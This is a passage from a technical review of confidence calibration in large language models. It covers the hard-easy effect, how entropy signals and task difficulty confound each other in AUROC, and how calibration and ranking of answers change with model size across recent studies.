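Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested stated confidence in 11 models with a task whose difficulty they could set exactly. The task, LifeEval, uses the same kind of question at every level of difficulty, whereas easy and hard benchmarks usually also differ in subject, format and number of options. A typical prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached, such as 25. The model guesses the age at death, perhaps 78, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

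US government life tables provide the right probability. If the guess is k and the allowed error is r years, the chance that the guess is close enough is

p = Σ S(i) × q(i), for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here S(i) is the chance that the person survives to age i, given the age already reached, and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The best possible guess is the one with the highest p, and difficulty is 1 minus that p. A range of 20 years on either side makes the question easy, while a range of one year makes it very hard. The prompt states the range, so the model has the information it needs to estimate the difficulty.

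With a range of one year, average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance of success was 9.6%. With a range of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

The pattern follows from simple arithmetic whenever confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Suppose that average confidence c depends on accuracy a along a straight line:

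c = α + βa

Overconfidence is the difference between the two:

c − a = α − (1 − β)a

If β is less than 1, overconfidence grows as accuracy falls. On LifeEval, accuracy rose by 82.4 points from the hardest range to the easiest, but confidence rose by only 46.3, so β is about 0.56. A line through the results for those two ranges shows overconfidence when accuracy is below about 66% and underconfidence when it is above. This threshold depends on α. A model with a high enough α is overconfident at every level of difficulty, but is still most overconfident on hard questions.

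Michael and colleagues measured the effect for each model as the slope of overconfidence on difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

| Model | Label in the study | Average score | Average confidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 |
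| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.18 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

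The average slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. The two groups scored almost the same at guessing ages, but the reasoning models were better at judging how likely their guesses were to be close enough. Claude Haiku 3 gave nearly the same average confidence whether the range was one year or 20.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled a chat model, may have reasoned at length, and the two Claude Sonnet models, labelled reasoning models, may not have. On a set of logic questions from the law school admission test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97%, like three of the models labelled as reasoning, while the Claude models scored 42% and 45%, closer to the chat models. Moving all three to the other group changes the average slopes to 0.13 and 0.67, so the contrast doesn't depend on how these three are labelled.

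Some models may also have remembered the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every response for specific values from the tables, and it found strong evidence of recall in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3. These models had some of the smallest slopes. Among responses with no such evidence, the average slopes were 0.20 and 0.73, but only 35 to 45 questions remained for each of those three models, and o3's slope rose to 0.41. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence that a small slope doesn't require remembering the tables, because its slope was 0.18 with 692 questions remaining.

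A model can show a hard-easy effect and still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose it can't tell which questions are hard and states 50% confidence on all of them. If half of the questions have a 90% success rate and the other half 10%, it is right half of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But it is 40 points overconfident on the hard questions and 40 points underconfident on the easy ones. Calibration groups answers by confidence, while the hard-easy effect groups them by difficulty, and only a model that recognises difficulty perfectly can do well on both. Failure to recognise difficulty is less likely to explain the effect in LifeEval, because the prompt gives the allowed error. The chat models were also poorly calibrated in the ordinary sense, with an average ECE of 0.150, compared with 0.037 for the reasoning models.

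Confidence may still be useful for ranking despite the effect. If confidence rises steadily with accuracy but too slowly, a fitted curve can rescale it to the right range. The correlation between confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models, so rescaling would work well for them. It averaged only 0.48 for the chat models, whose confidence lacks much of the information needed for a correction.

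It is less clear how far these results apply to mathematics or science. Most models scored within a few points of LifeEval's ceiling of 56.8%, so its hard questions are hard because of chance, not poor reasoning. A competition problem has a ceiling of 100%, and its difficulty is often not clear from its wording. However, Michael and colleagues' other benchmarks show the same pattern as LifeEval. GPT-4o was right on 36% of the law school questions with an average confidence of 86%, while o3 was right on 98% of a set of school reading questions with an average confidence of 76%. These two sets had only 86 and 173 usable questions, and they differ in much more than difficulty.

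### How difficulty passes for self-knowledge

The two-question example from the start of the report showed that a score can have a high pooled AUROC just because it separates easy questions from hard ones. Token entropy can get a high pooled AUROC in the same way. Suppose all ten traces of an easy problem have low entropy and nine are right, while all ten traces of a hard problem have high entropy and one is right.

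The ten right and ten wrong traces make 100 pairs of one right and one wrong trace. In 81 pairs, the right trace comes from the easy problem and the wrong one from the hard problem, so the right trace has lower entropy. In one pair, the right trace comes from the hard problem and has higher entropy. In the remaining 18 pairs, both traces come from the same problem and have equal entropy. Each tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90, but the within-problem AUROC is 0.50.

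In this setup, if the model solves the easy problem with probability p and the hard one with probability 1 − p, the expected share of winning pairs is p² and the share of ties is 2p(1 − p). Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is p² + p(1 − p) = p. The same entropy score gets an AUROC of 0.90 when the success rates are 90% and 10%, but only 0.60 when they are 60% and 40%. Adding very easy and nearly impossible questions to a benchmark can therefore raise the AUROC without any change in the model or the signal, so comparing AUROCs from benchmarks with different mixtures of difficulty is unsafe.

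In real models, the part of a signal that reflects difficulty can be available before the model writes anything. Yeom, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?*, sampled 40 answers to each problem in the MATH training set from four models. Problems with higher human difficulty levels had more distinct answers. The researchers then trained a linear model to predict answer entropy from the language model's internal activations at the end of the question. On new problems, the predicted entropy rose with the human difficulty level, and it was higher still on problems from the AMC and AIME competitions.

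Such a prediction is useful for deciding how many answers to sample. Yeom and colleagues allow between one and 40 samples, in proportion to the predicted entropy, so a question with a predicted entropy of 2 bits gets about 16 samples. On MATH-500, this used 57% to 77% fewer tokens than always sampling 40 answers, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. But the prediction can't help choose among answers to the same question. If a signal's pooled AUROC is no better than that of such a prediction, there is little reason to think the signal detects errors as such.

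Sorting questions into difficulty bands only partly controls for difficulty, since questions within a band still vary. Comparing answers to the same question is safer. *REWIND* did this by sampling repeated answers to MATH-500 questions. On 88% of the questions with both right and wrong answers, the wrong answers had a higher mean token entropy on average, and on 56% of these questions it was at least 70% higher.

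This looks much stronger than the within-problem AUROC of 0.532 for mean entropy reported earlier from Zhou and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from averaging, because comparing the averages of ten right and ten wrong answers is much less noisy than comparing two single answers. If the entropies follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.65 for single answers would put such averages in the right order 89% of the time. *REWIND* also reports an AUROC of 0.746 for single answers, but that figure pools different questions, so it doesn't show how well entropy separates right from wrong answers to the same question. The paper's results suggest that mean entropy contains some information beyond difficulty on MATH-500, but they don't rule out that wrong answers were longer or cut off.

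### Which signals reveal difficulty

The ranking of signals for estimating difficulty is fairly clear. Bao and colleagues used 500 problems each from HARP and E2H-AMC. For each model tested, they measured a problem's difficulty by the error rate of the other seven models. The table shows each signal's rank correlation with difficulty, both for all problems and for only those the tested model answered correctly.

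| Signal | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, correct only | E2H-AMC, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy of answers | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Solution length | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The model answered seven versions of each problem that had the same meaning, such as a dialogue, an outline and a Chinese translation. Disagreement across rewordings was the share of the 21 possible pairs of answers that differed. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved a problem about complex numbers that most of the other models failed on. On the seven rewordings, it gave the correct option twice, a wrong option three times and no readable answer twice. Four pairs agreed, so the disagreement was 17/21, or 0.81.

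When only correct answers are counted, the relation between answer entropy and difficulty weakens slightly but remains, so it cannot be due only to entropy detecting the tested model's own mistakes. A model's answers are more scattered on problems that other models fail, even when its own answer is right. This makes entropy useful for estimating difficulty, but an error detector based on it will flag many right answers to hard problems.

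Among wrong answers, the correlation between semantic entropy and difficulty fell to 0.14. Most of these problems are hard, so their difficulty varies less. A model's wrong answers may also be about equally scattered whether other models find the problem easy or hard. In either case, when a model is wrong, its semantic entropy is a weak predictor of whether a different model would do better.

Mean token entropy was clearly a weaker signal than answer entropy. Bao and colleagues tested token entropy on eight models and semantic entropy on four per benchmark, but the gap was no smaller on the models tested with both. Outside mathematics, the correlation for token entropy was sometimes negative on reading comprehension and logic problems, while the correlation for disagreement across rewordings stayed between 0.24 and 0.48 in all nine combinations of model and task.

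One likely reason is the low entropy of digits, described earlier. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) compared token entropy with a probe trained to estimate difficulty from a model's internal activations. When the model wrote numbers, entropy was mostly close to zero, but the probe indicated greater difficulty. A wrong number can make a solution wrong even if the model assigned it a probability near 100%.

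The correlations with difficulty for stated reports fell between those for the two kinds of entropy. When Bao and colleagues asked models for the probability that they would answer correctly, the resulting uncertainty correlated with difficulty at 0.39 on HARP and 0.29 on E2H-AMC. Asking for a difficulty rating from 1 to 5 instead raised the correlations to 0.47 and 0.39. The rating takes one short reply, while semantic entropy takes seven extra solutions, so the rating is probably the better place to start for a rough estimate of difficulty.

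Even a good estimate of difficulty has limited practical value. Bao and colleagues used disagreement across rewordings to decide which problems to send to GPT-5.5. They chose problems with moderate disagreement because both models often fail on the hardest ones. On 280 test questions, this method beat the best alternative by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, and in three of four comparisons that alternative was random selection.

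### Do right answers to hard problems have more entropy or less?

The studies mostly agree that right answers have less entropy than wrong ones on easy problems, but they seem to contradict each other on hard problems.

Chen and colleagues report that their model's correct answers contained fewer high-entropy tokens than its wrong answers on easy problems, but more on hard ones. They interpret the higher count on hard problems as exploration, in which the model has to try several approaches and each choice between them produces high entropy. Their training method therefore penalises wrong answers for having too many high-entropy tokens on easy problems and too few on hard ones.

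Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, found no such reversal. They measured the average entropy of each step in solutions to four sets of mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. For all five models, correct solutions ended at lower entropy than incorrect ones on every set, though the decline was weaker for two Qwen3 models on MATH and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. The change in entropy at a single step barely distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.49 to 0.53).

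The two studies measure different things, so both findings could be true of the same traces. Suppose a correct trace for a hard problem has 12,000 tokens, a wrong one has 8,000, and 5% of the tokens in each are high-entropy. The correct trace then has 600 high-entropy tokens and the wrong one has 400, which matches what Chen and colleagues found. Suppose also that only 20 of the 600 are in the correct trace's last 2,000 tokens, while the 400 are spread evenly, which puts 100 in the wrong trace's last 2,000. The correct trace then also ends at lower entropy, as Wei and colleagues found.

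Length probably explains much of Chen and colleagues' result. They count a token if its entropy is in the top 5% of the current batch and it belongs to a list of reasoning words such as "but" and "therefore". A trace that is twice as long will usually contain about twice as many of these tokens. They argue mathematically that length grows roughly in line with this count, and on hard problems their correct answers were longer and contained more high-entropy tokens. Dividing the count by the number of tokens in the trace would show whether anything besides length is involved.

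The finding that correct answers to hard problems were longer conflicts with most of the evidence in the previous section. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, sampled 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models and compared traces for the same question. Shorter traces were more often right, most consistently on the three hardest levels of HARP. Differences in how the models were trained may explain the disagreement. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tune their model on examples whose length rises as the success rate falls. After such training, an unusually short answer to a hard problem may mean that the model mistook the problem for an easy one.

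Some weaker evidence suggests that exploration helps on hard problems. *ReasonOps* (2026) sorts the steps of a trace into committal ones, such as drawing an inference, and reflective ones, such as proposing a hypothesis. On easy problems, the surplus of committal steps was 44% in correct traces and 8% in incorrect ones, and it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76. On hard problems, the difference was less obvious, and proposing hypotheses may have helped. Gwak and colleagues examined a few of Qwen3-8B's solutions to problems from a 2025 competition and found that wrong traces could be shorter than right ones and that entropy varied a good deal in both.

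Wei and colleagues' result has a different weakness, because the tested models only computed probabilities for solutions that other models had written. The entropy therefore partly measures how unfamiliar the text was. The solutions also averaged only four to six steps, and a model that writes its own trace of thousands of tokens, with several false starts, may behave differently. Judging by their numbers, each question seems to have had one solution, in which case the correct and incorrect solutions came from different questions. Correct solutions tend to come from easier questions, which tend to have lower entropy. The lower entropy at the end of correct solutions may therefore be partly another effect of question difficulty rather than a sign of self-knowledge.

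*ERR+* (2026) avoids borrowed text by using models' own attempts at the 2024 AIME competition. The running average of entropy fell more sharply in correct traces than in incorrect ones. However, the paper's overall comparison combines traces from different problems, and its single-problem example has just one correct and one incorrect trace.

Pooling can't easily explain the reversal that Chen and colleagues found. If the right answers in the hard group come from its easier problems, they should be shorter and have fewer high-entropy tokens, but Chen and colleagues observed the opposite. So pooling may exaggerate Wei and colleagues' finding, but it would tend to hide the reversal.

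On balance, lower entropy near the end of a trace is the safer of the two patterns to rely on, mainly because Zhou and colleagues also found that the end of a trace was better than the start at separating right from wrong answers to the same problem. A raw count of high-entropy tokens is a poor error signal at any level of difficulty. If Chen and colleagues are right, the count's relationship to error reverses between easy and hard problems, and a single threshold would reject the longer explorations that solve the hard ones. Settling the dispute would require sampling many traces per problem from the same model and computing the count, the count per token and the entropy near the end for each trace. Traces would have to be compared only with others for the same problem, and separate samples would have to be used to decide which problems are hard.

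## Comparing the signals across model sizes

A benchmark that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one, so comparing model sizes on the same benchmark partly means comparing levels of difficulty. Researchers often report that confidence becomes more reliable as models grow. This may mean better calibration or better ranking of right answers above wrong ones, and calibration can improve without any change in ranking.

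### Constant confidence and rising accuracy

Suppose three models of increasing size state 90% confidence in every answer, and their accuracy is 50%, 70% and 88%. The table includes the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate among accepted answers as a system accepts more answers, starting with the most confident. Lower is better, and accepting answers in random order gives the model's overall error rate.

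| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Every measure except AUROC improves, although the stated confidence contains no information about which answers are wrong. A fourth model with 99% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.09, worse than the third model's, because a stated confidence of 90% would be too low.

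Real models can come close to this. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (grade-school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The models replied with only an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Median confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both benchmarks, while accuracy rose with size in every family.

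| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
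| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

Gemma 3 on ARC is very close to the constant-confidence example. Its ECE fell by a factor of ten as model size increased, but its AUROC stayed near chance. On TruthfulQA, though, the 12B version ranked its answers better than the smaller versions did. Qwen2.5 improved in both calibration and ranking on both benchmarks. The three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, had AUROCs between 0.468 and 0.538 throughout.

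Part of Qwen2.5's improvement in ranking may come from larger models guessing less often. The AUROC ceiling on ARC, by the formula given earlier for four-option questions, is about 0.67 for the smallest model and 0.985 for the largest. The smallest model got 13% of the way from chance to its ceiling and the largest got 32%, so the improvement remains but is less dramatic than in the raw figures.

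Shen also shuffled the TruthfulQA answer options before running any model, because the right option came first in all 817 questions in the version used. A model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%, which could have distorted the comparison.

### No single correction for a given size

How much a model's confidence needs correcting depends on the task as well as the model. Shen used temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each stated confidence by a number T. This is unrelated to the sampling temperature. Shen chose T to minimise ECE on 200 marked questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best T was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, so a stated 90% becomes 91% on ARC and 56% on TruthfulQA. For Gemma 3 4B, it becomes 66% on ARC and 51% on TruthfulQA.

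Temperature scaling can't calibrate the smallest models. It divides the log-odds by a positive number T, so a confidence above 50% stays above 50%. Qwen2.5 0.5B was right on only 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its ECE after temperature scaling could not be lower than 0.276. The measured value was 0.283. Platt scaling can also shift the log-odds up or down, and it reduced the ECE to 0.060. A study that used only temperature scaling would therefore make small models look harder to calibrate than they are.

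Shen then looked for confidence thresholds that would, with 95% certainty, keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark had one. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B qualified on ARC mainly because they were rarely wrong, and their thresholds accepted 93.3% and 99.8% of the answers. Confidence itself was of some use in the third case, the 14B model on TruthfulQA, where the threshold accepted only 43.6% of the answers and lowered the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%.

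### Evidence that ranking improves with size

The most consistent evidence for better ranking comes from two pairs of reasoning models. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) focuses mainly on a score based on the wording of a trace, but it also reports the AUROC of stated confidence and of semantic entropy over ten samples. Its three benchmarks are all multiple-choice.

| Benchmark and signal | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
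|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, stated confidence | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.832 |
| GPQA-Diamond, stated confidence | 0.633 | 0.655 | 0.727 | 0.835 |
| MMLU-Pro, stated confidence | 0.639 | 0.747 | 0.826 | 0.848 |
| BBH, semantic entropy | 0.732 | 0.727 | 0.819 | 0.779 |
| GPQA-Diamond, semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.646 | 0.760 |
| MMLU-Pro, semantic entropy | 0.707 | 0.797 | 0.873 | 0.756 |

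Stated confidence ranked answers better in the larger model in all six comparisons, while semantic entropy did so in only two. Trace length was a worse signal for Qwen3 14B than for Qwen3 4B on all three benchmarks. So the improvement with size seems specific to stated confidence, perhaps because larger models are better at expressing their uncertainty as a number.

Some of the differences are too small to mean much. A rise of 0.022 on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, is well within the noise. The results for the two models in a pair also don't always cover the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, 225 of 300 responses were usable for Qwen3 4B and 296 for Qwen3 14B. If the unusable responses were mostly to hard questions, the smaller model's results come from an easier set.

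The SELFDOUBT score does not depend on size in any simple way. Pandey and colleagues count the hedging phrases in a trace, such as "maybe", and divide by one more than the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check". They combine this ratio with stated confidence. Across seven models, traces without any hedging were right 96.1% of the time. Accuracy on these traces was 96.1% for both Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B and 96.6% for GPT-OSS 120B. It was 90.3% for Qwen3 4B, but that is based on 31 traces. The share of traces without hedging depended more on model family than on size, ranging from 4% to 10% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 30% for GPT-OSS.

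### A trend that depends on how confidence is read

In Fan and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, the printed confidence of larger models was no better for ranking answers than that of smaller models. The table gives the results for three sizes of Qwen3 before further training. The last row uses the expected value described earlier, which averages over the digits the model might have printed.

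| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26.8% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| ECE, printed number | 0.531 | 0.468 | 0.474 |
| AUROC, printed number | 0.691 | 0.641 | 0.640 |
| AUROC, expected value | 0.717 | 0.765 | 0.772 |

Ranking appears to get slightly worse with model size when measured from the printed number alone, but better when measured from the token probabilities. The larger models' digit probabilities contain more information about correctness, but more of it is lost when the model prints a single number.

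Further training changes the pattern again. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the AUROC of the printed number rose with model size, from 0.782 to 0.813 and 0.820. With the calibration reward RLCR, it was 0.853, 0.836 and 0.837, from the smallest model to the largest. These results come from one training seed, so differences of one or two hundredths may be due to chance. They still count against a general rule that larger models rank their answers better, because both the training and the way of reading the confidence can reverse the order.

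### Measures that reward accuracy

In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on SimpleQA, MedQA (medical examination questions) and 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Larger and more accurate models tended to have lower ECE, lower AURC and a higher Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), a measure the paper introduces.

BAS assumes a user who accepts an answer if its confidence is at least t. An accepted right answer earns 1 point, an accepted wrong one costs t/(1 − t) points, and a rejected answer earns nothing. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives a score for each answer with stated confidence s:

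right answer: s

wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.90 and a wrong one −1.40. At 99%, the scores are 0.99 and −3.62. A wrong answer at 100% would score minus infinity, so an evaluator has to cap the confidence just below 100%, and the choice of cap can greatly affect the result.

The three constant-confidence models above would have BAS values of −0.25, 0.21 and 0.62. BAS, like ECE and AURC, therefore improves with accuracy even if the confidence is useless for ranking. The size groups are also unreliable. One labelled 10 to 20 billion parameters includes the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and most of the comparisons are between different model families.

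The Mistral models allow a closer look, because Wu and colleagues tested three sizes from that family. AURC has a known value for a random order (the error rate) and for a perfect one. If a is the accuracy, the perfect value is

AURC_best = 1 − a + a ln a

The last column below shows where each model falls between the random value and the perfect one. This removes most of the advantage that comes from accuracy alone.

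| Benchmark | Mistral model | Accuracy | AURC, random order | AURC, measured | AURC, perfect order | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Small | 10.9% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0% |
| SimpleQA | Medium | 20.2% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 18% |
| SimpleQA | Large | 28.7% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 9% |
| MedQA | Small | 80.0% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 50% |
| MedQA | Medium | 84.8% | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 51% |
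| MedQA | Large | 75.3% | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 83% |
| AIME | Small | 5.0% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 47% |
| AIME | Medium | 30.0% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 55% |
| AIME | Large | 43.3% | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 85% |

On MedQA and AIME, the largest model ranked its answers best. Higher accuracy can't explain the MedQA result, because the largest model was the least accurate there. The AIME result is much weaker evidence because Mistral Small solved only three problems. On SimpleQA, none of the three models ranked its answers well.

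Larger models can also be extremely overconfident. On AIME, GPT-4o was right more often than Mistral Small (11.7% vs. 5.0%), but its BAS was far lower (−5.06 vs. −1.68). A score that low is possible only if the model gave many wrong answers with nearly 100% confidence.

### Size and reasoning effort

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, compared the effects of model size and amount of reasoning. They asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a 95% interval for each. Nine of the models could reason, and most of these ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

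The intervals were much too narrow. They contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort. Larger models did better within a family. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the reasoning models, more effort widened the intervals but did not significantly improve how often they contained the true value.

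The larger models' advantage may come mostly from better estimates. Opus had a median error of about 23% and Haiku about 91%. If both gave intervals of 10% on either side of the estimate, Opus's intervals would contain the truth more often because its estimates were closer, so its better calibration would again come from accuracy. Hobor and colleagues don't report whether a model gave wider intervals on questions where its errors were larger, which would be the equivalent of ranking.

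More reasoning effort brought "no consistent benefit" across the models as a group, but that finding is a poor guide to any one model. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium, and the errors of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano fell too. DeepSeek-Reasoner seemed to get worse with more effort, but at low effort it used up its token limit and gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions. The few it did answer were probably easier. Hobor and colleagues inferred model size from product tiers because the developers don't publish parameter counts.

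### Token entropy below 3 billion parameters

Token entropy may depend on model size in a different way. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) argues that token entropy is useless in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Mudgal tested seven pairs of a small and a larger model on five benchmarks of short-answer questions. In 32 of the 35 combinations of pair and benchmark, the small model's mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits, whether its answers were right or wrong.

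The samples are small, with 20 to 50 questions per combination. The seven pairs contain only four small models, so there are at most 20 distinct combinations of small model and benchmark. SmolLM2 360M scored 70% on WinoGrande in one pairing and 40% in another, which shows how noisy the accuracy figures are. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0% on the same benchmark. Every question there has two options, so guessing would give about 50%, and the software probably failed to recognise many of the model's answers.

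The entropy values are hard to believe as well. In one example, Qwen2.5 0.5B answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples for the same question gave D, A, B, D and C. Mudgal puts the probability of every token in such replies above 99.9%. If "D" had that probability, the chance of getting three other letters in five samples would be about one in 100 million.

The entropies have the same problem. The answer entropy of those five samples is 1.92 bits. All the uncertainty in an answer comes from the tokens that lead to it, so the token entropies of a reply must, on average, add up to at least the answer entropy. Mudgal limited replies to 128 tokens, so the mean token entropy should be at least 0.015 bits, and far higher if the replies were only a few tokens long. Five samples give only a rough estimate of the answer entropy, but they rule out a value near zero. The reported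 entropy probably comes from a different prompt, setting or part of the reply than the samples do.

Token scores did differ between right and wrong answers in the three small models described earlier. Liu and colleagues and Mallappa each tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and Grünefeld and colleagues tested the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In Mallappa's test, however, length explained the difference. All three models wrote out their reasoning, while Mudgal's mostly gave answers of a few tokens, so whether a model reasons in writing probably matters more than whether it has 3 billion parameters.

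Size may still matter on some tasks. Liu and colleagues also compared 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models on ReClor, a set of difficult logical reading questions with four options. For the smaller model, tail confidence and the trained network were only slightly better than chance. For the larger one, the network did much better at almost every input length, while tail confidence came close to the network only when computed over the longest stretches. The smaller model may have guessed more often, which would lower the AUROC of any signal.

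Mudgal also found that a system can use semantic entropy to choose which questions to pass to a larger model. The largest gains, 50 percentage points, came when SmolLM2 360M passed questions to Phi-3.5-mini. But Mudgal did not compare this with passing the same number of questions at random. On HellaSwag the system passed 80% of the questions to the second model, and if that model is much stronger, passing a random 80% would also raise accuracy a good deal. The method did not help with Gemma 3 1B, which repeated the same wrong answers and so had semantic entropy close to zero.

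### Does entropy fall with size but ignore difficulty?

Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, claims that larger models have lower token entropy, but that entropy does not change with task difficulty at any model size. Gamal Eldin tested three Llama models on 18 physics and mathematics tasks in three categories: textbook results, derivations with altered physical laws, and more extreme versions of these.

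| Model | Mean entropy in the three categories (nats) | Accuracy in the three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.339, 0.361, 0.357 | 67%, 17%, 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.360, 0.354, 0.332 | 67%, 0%, 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.091, 0.103, 0.102 | 100%, 67%, 17% |

The evidence that entropy falls with size comes from the 70B model alone, since the 3B and 8B models had almost the same entropy. The claim about difficulty is based on six tasks per category. Given the spread of the entropies, the difference between two category means for the 3B model has a margin of error of about 0.1 nats, nearly a third of that model's average entropy. Gamal Eldin also counts entropy as flat if it changes by less than 0.10 nats between categories, so the 70B model's entropy could almost double and still count as flat.

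Category averages don't show whether entropy separates right from wrong answers. Suppose 90% of the answers in an easy category are right, and entropy is 0.15 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. In a hard category, 60% are right, and entropy is 0.10 for right answers and 0.275 for wrong ones. Both categories have a mean entropy of 0.17, but every right answer has lower entropy than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1.

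Gamal Eldin repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini with 1,000 problems per category. Accuracy was 95.0%, 81.9% and 61.8%, and mean entropy was 0.172, 0.167 and 0.186 nats. This is much better evidence that mean entropy varies only weakly with difficulty, and it fits Bao and colleagues' low correlations. But the test covers only one model, so it provides no evidence about the effect of model size, and it again compares categories instead of right and wrong answers.

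The paper also offers a theoretical argument that entropy can't signal correctness, because the model's parameters, the temperature and the preceding text fully determine it. But the same three factors also determine how likely the model is to answer correctly, so entropy and correctness can be related.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) is a larger study of model size and entropy, but it compares entropy with log loss on human text instead of with correctness. Log loss is the average negative log-probability a model assigns to the words people wrote. A model is entropy-calibrated if the average entropy of the text it generates equals this loss. The study covered four families of base models (models without instruction tuning), with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models' entropy was higher than their log loss, and the gap grew as they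 wrote longer texts.

The size of the gap followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

error ∝ N^b

For Wikipedia articles and stories, b was about −0.05, so a model ten times larger has an error only 11% smaller. For code, b was about −0.3, so a model ten times larger has half the error. Cao and colleagues suggest that models derail when they generate something they rarely saw in training. Prose has a longer tail of rare words than code, so a larger model trained on more text keeps encountering new rare cases.

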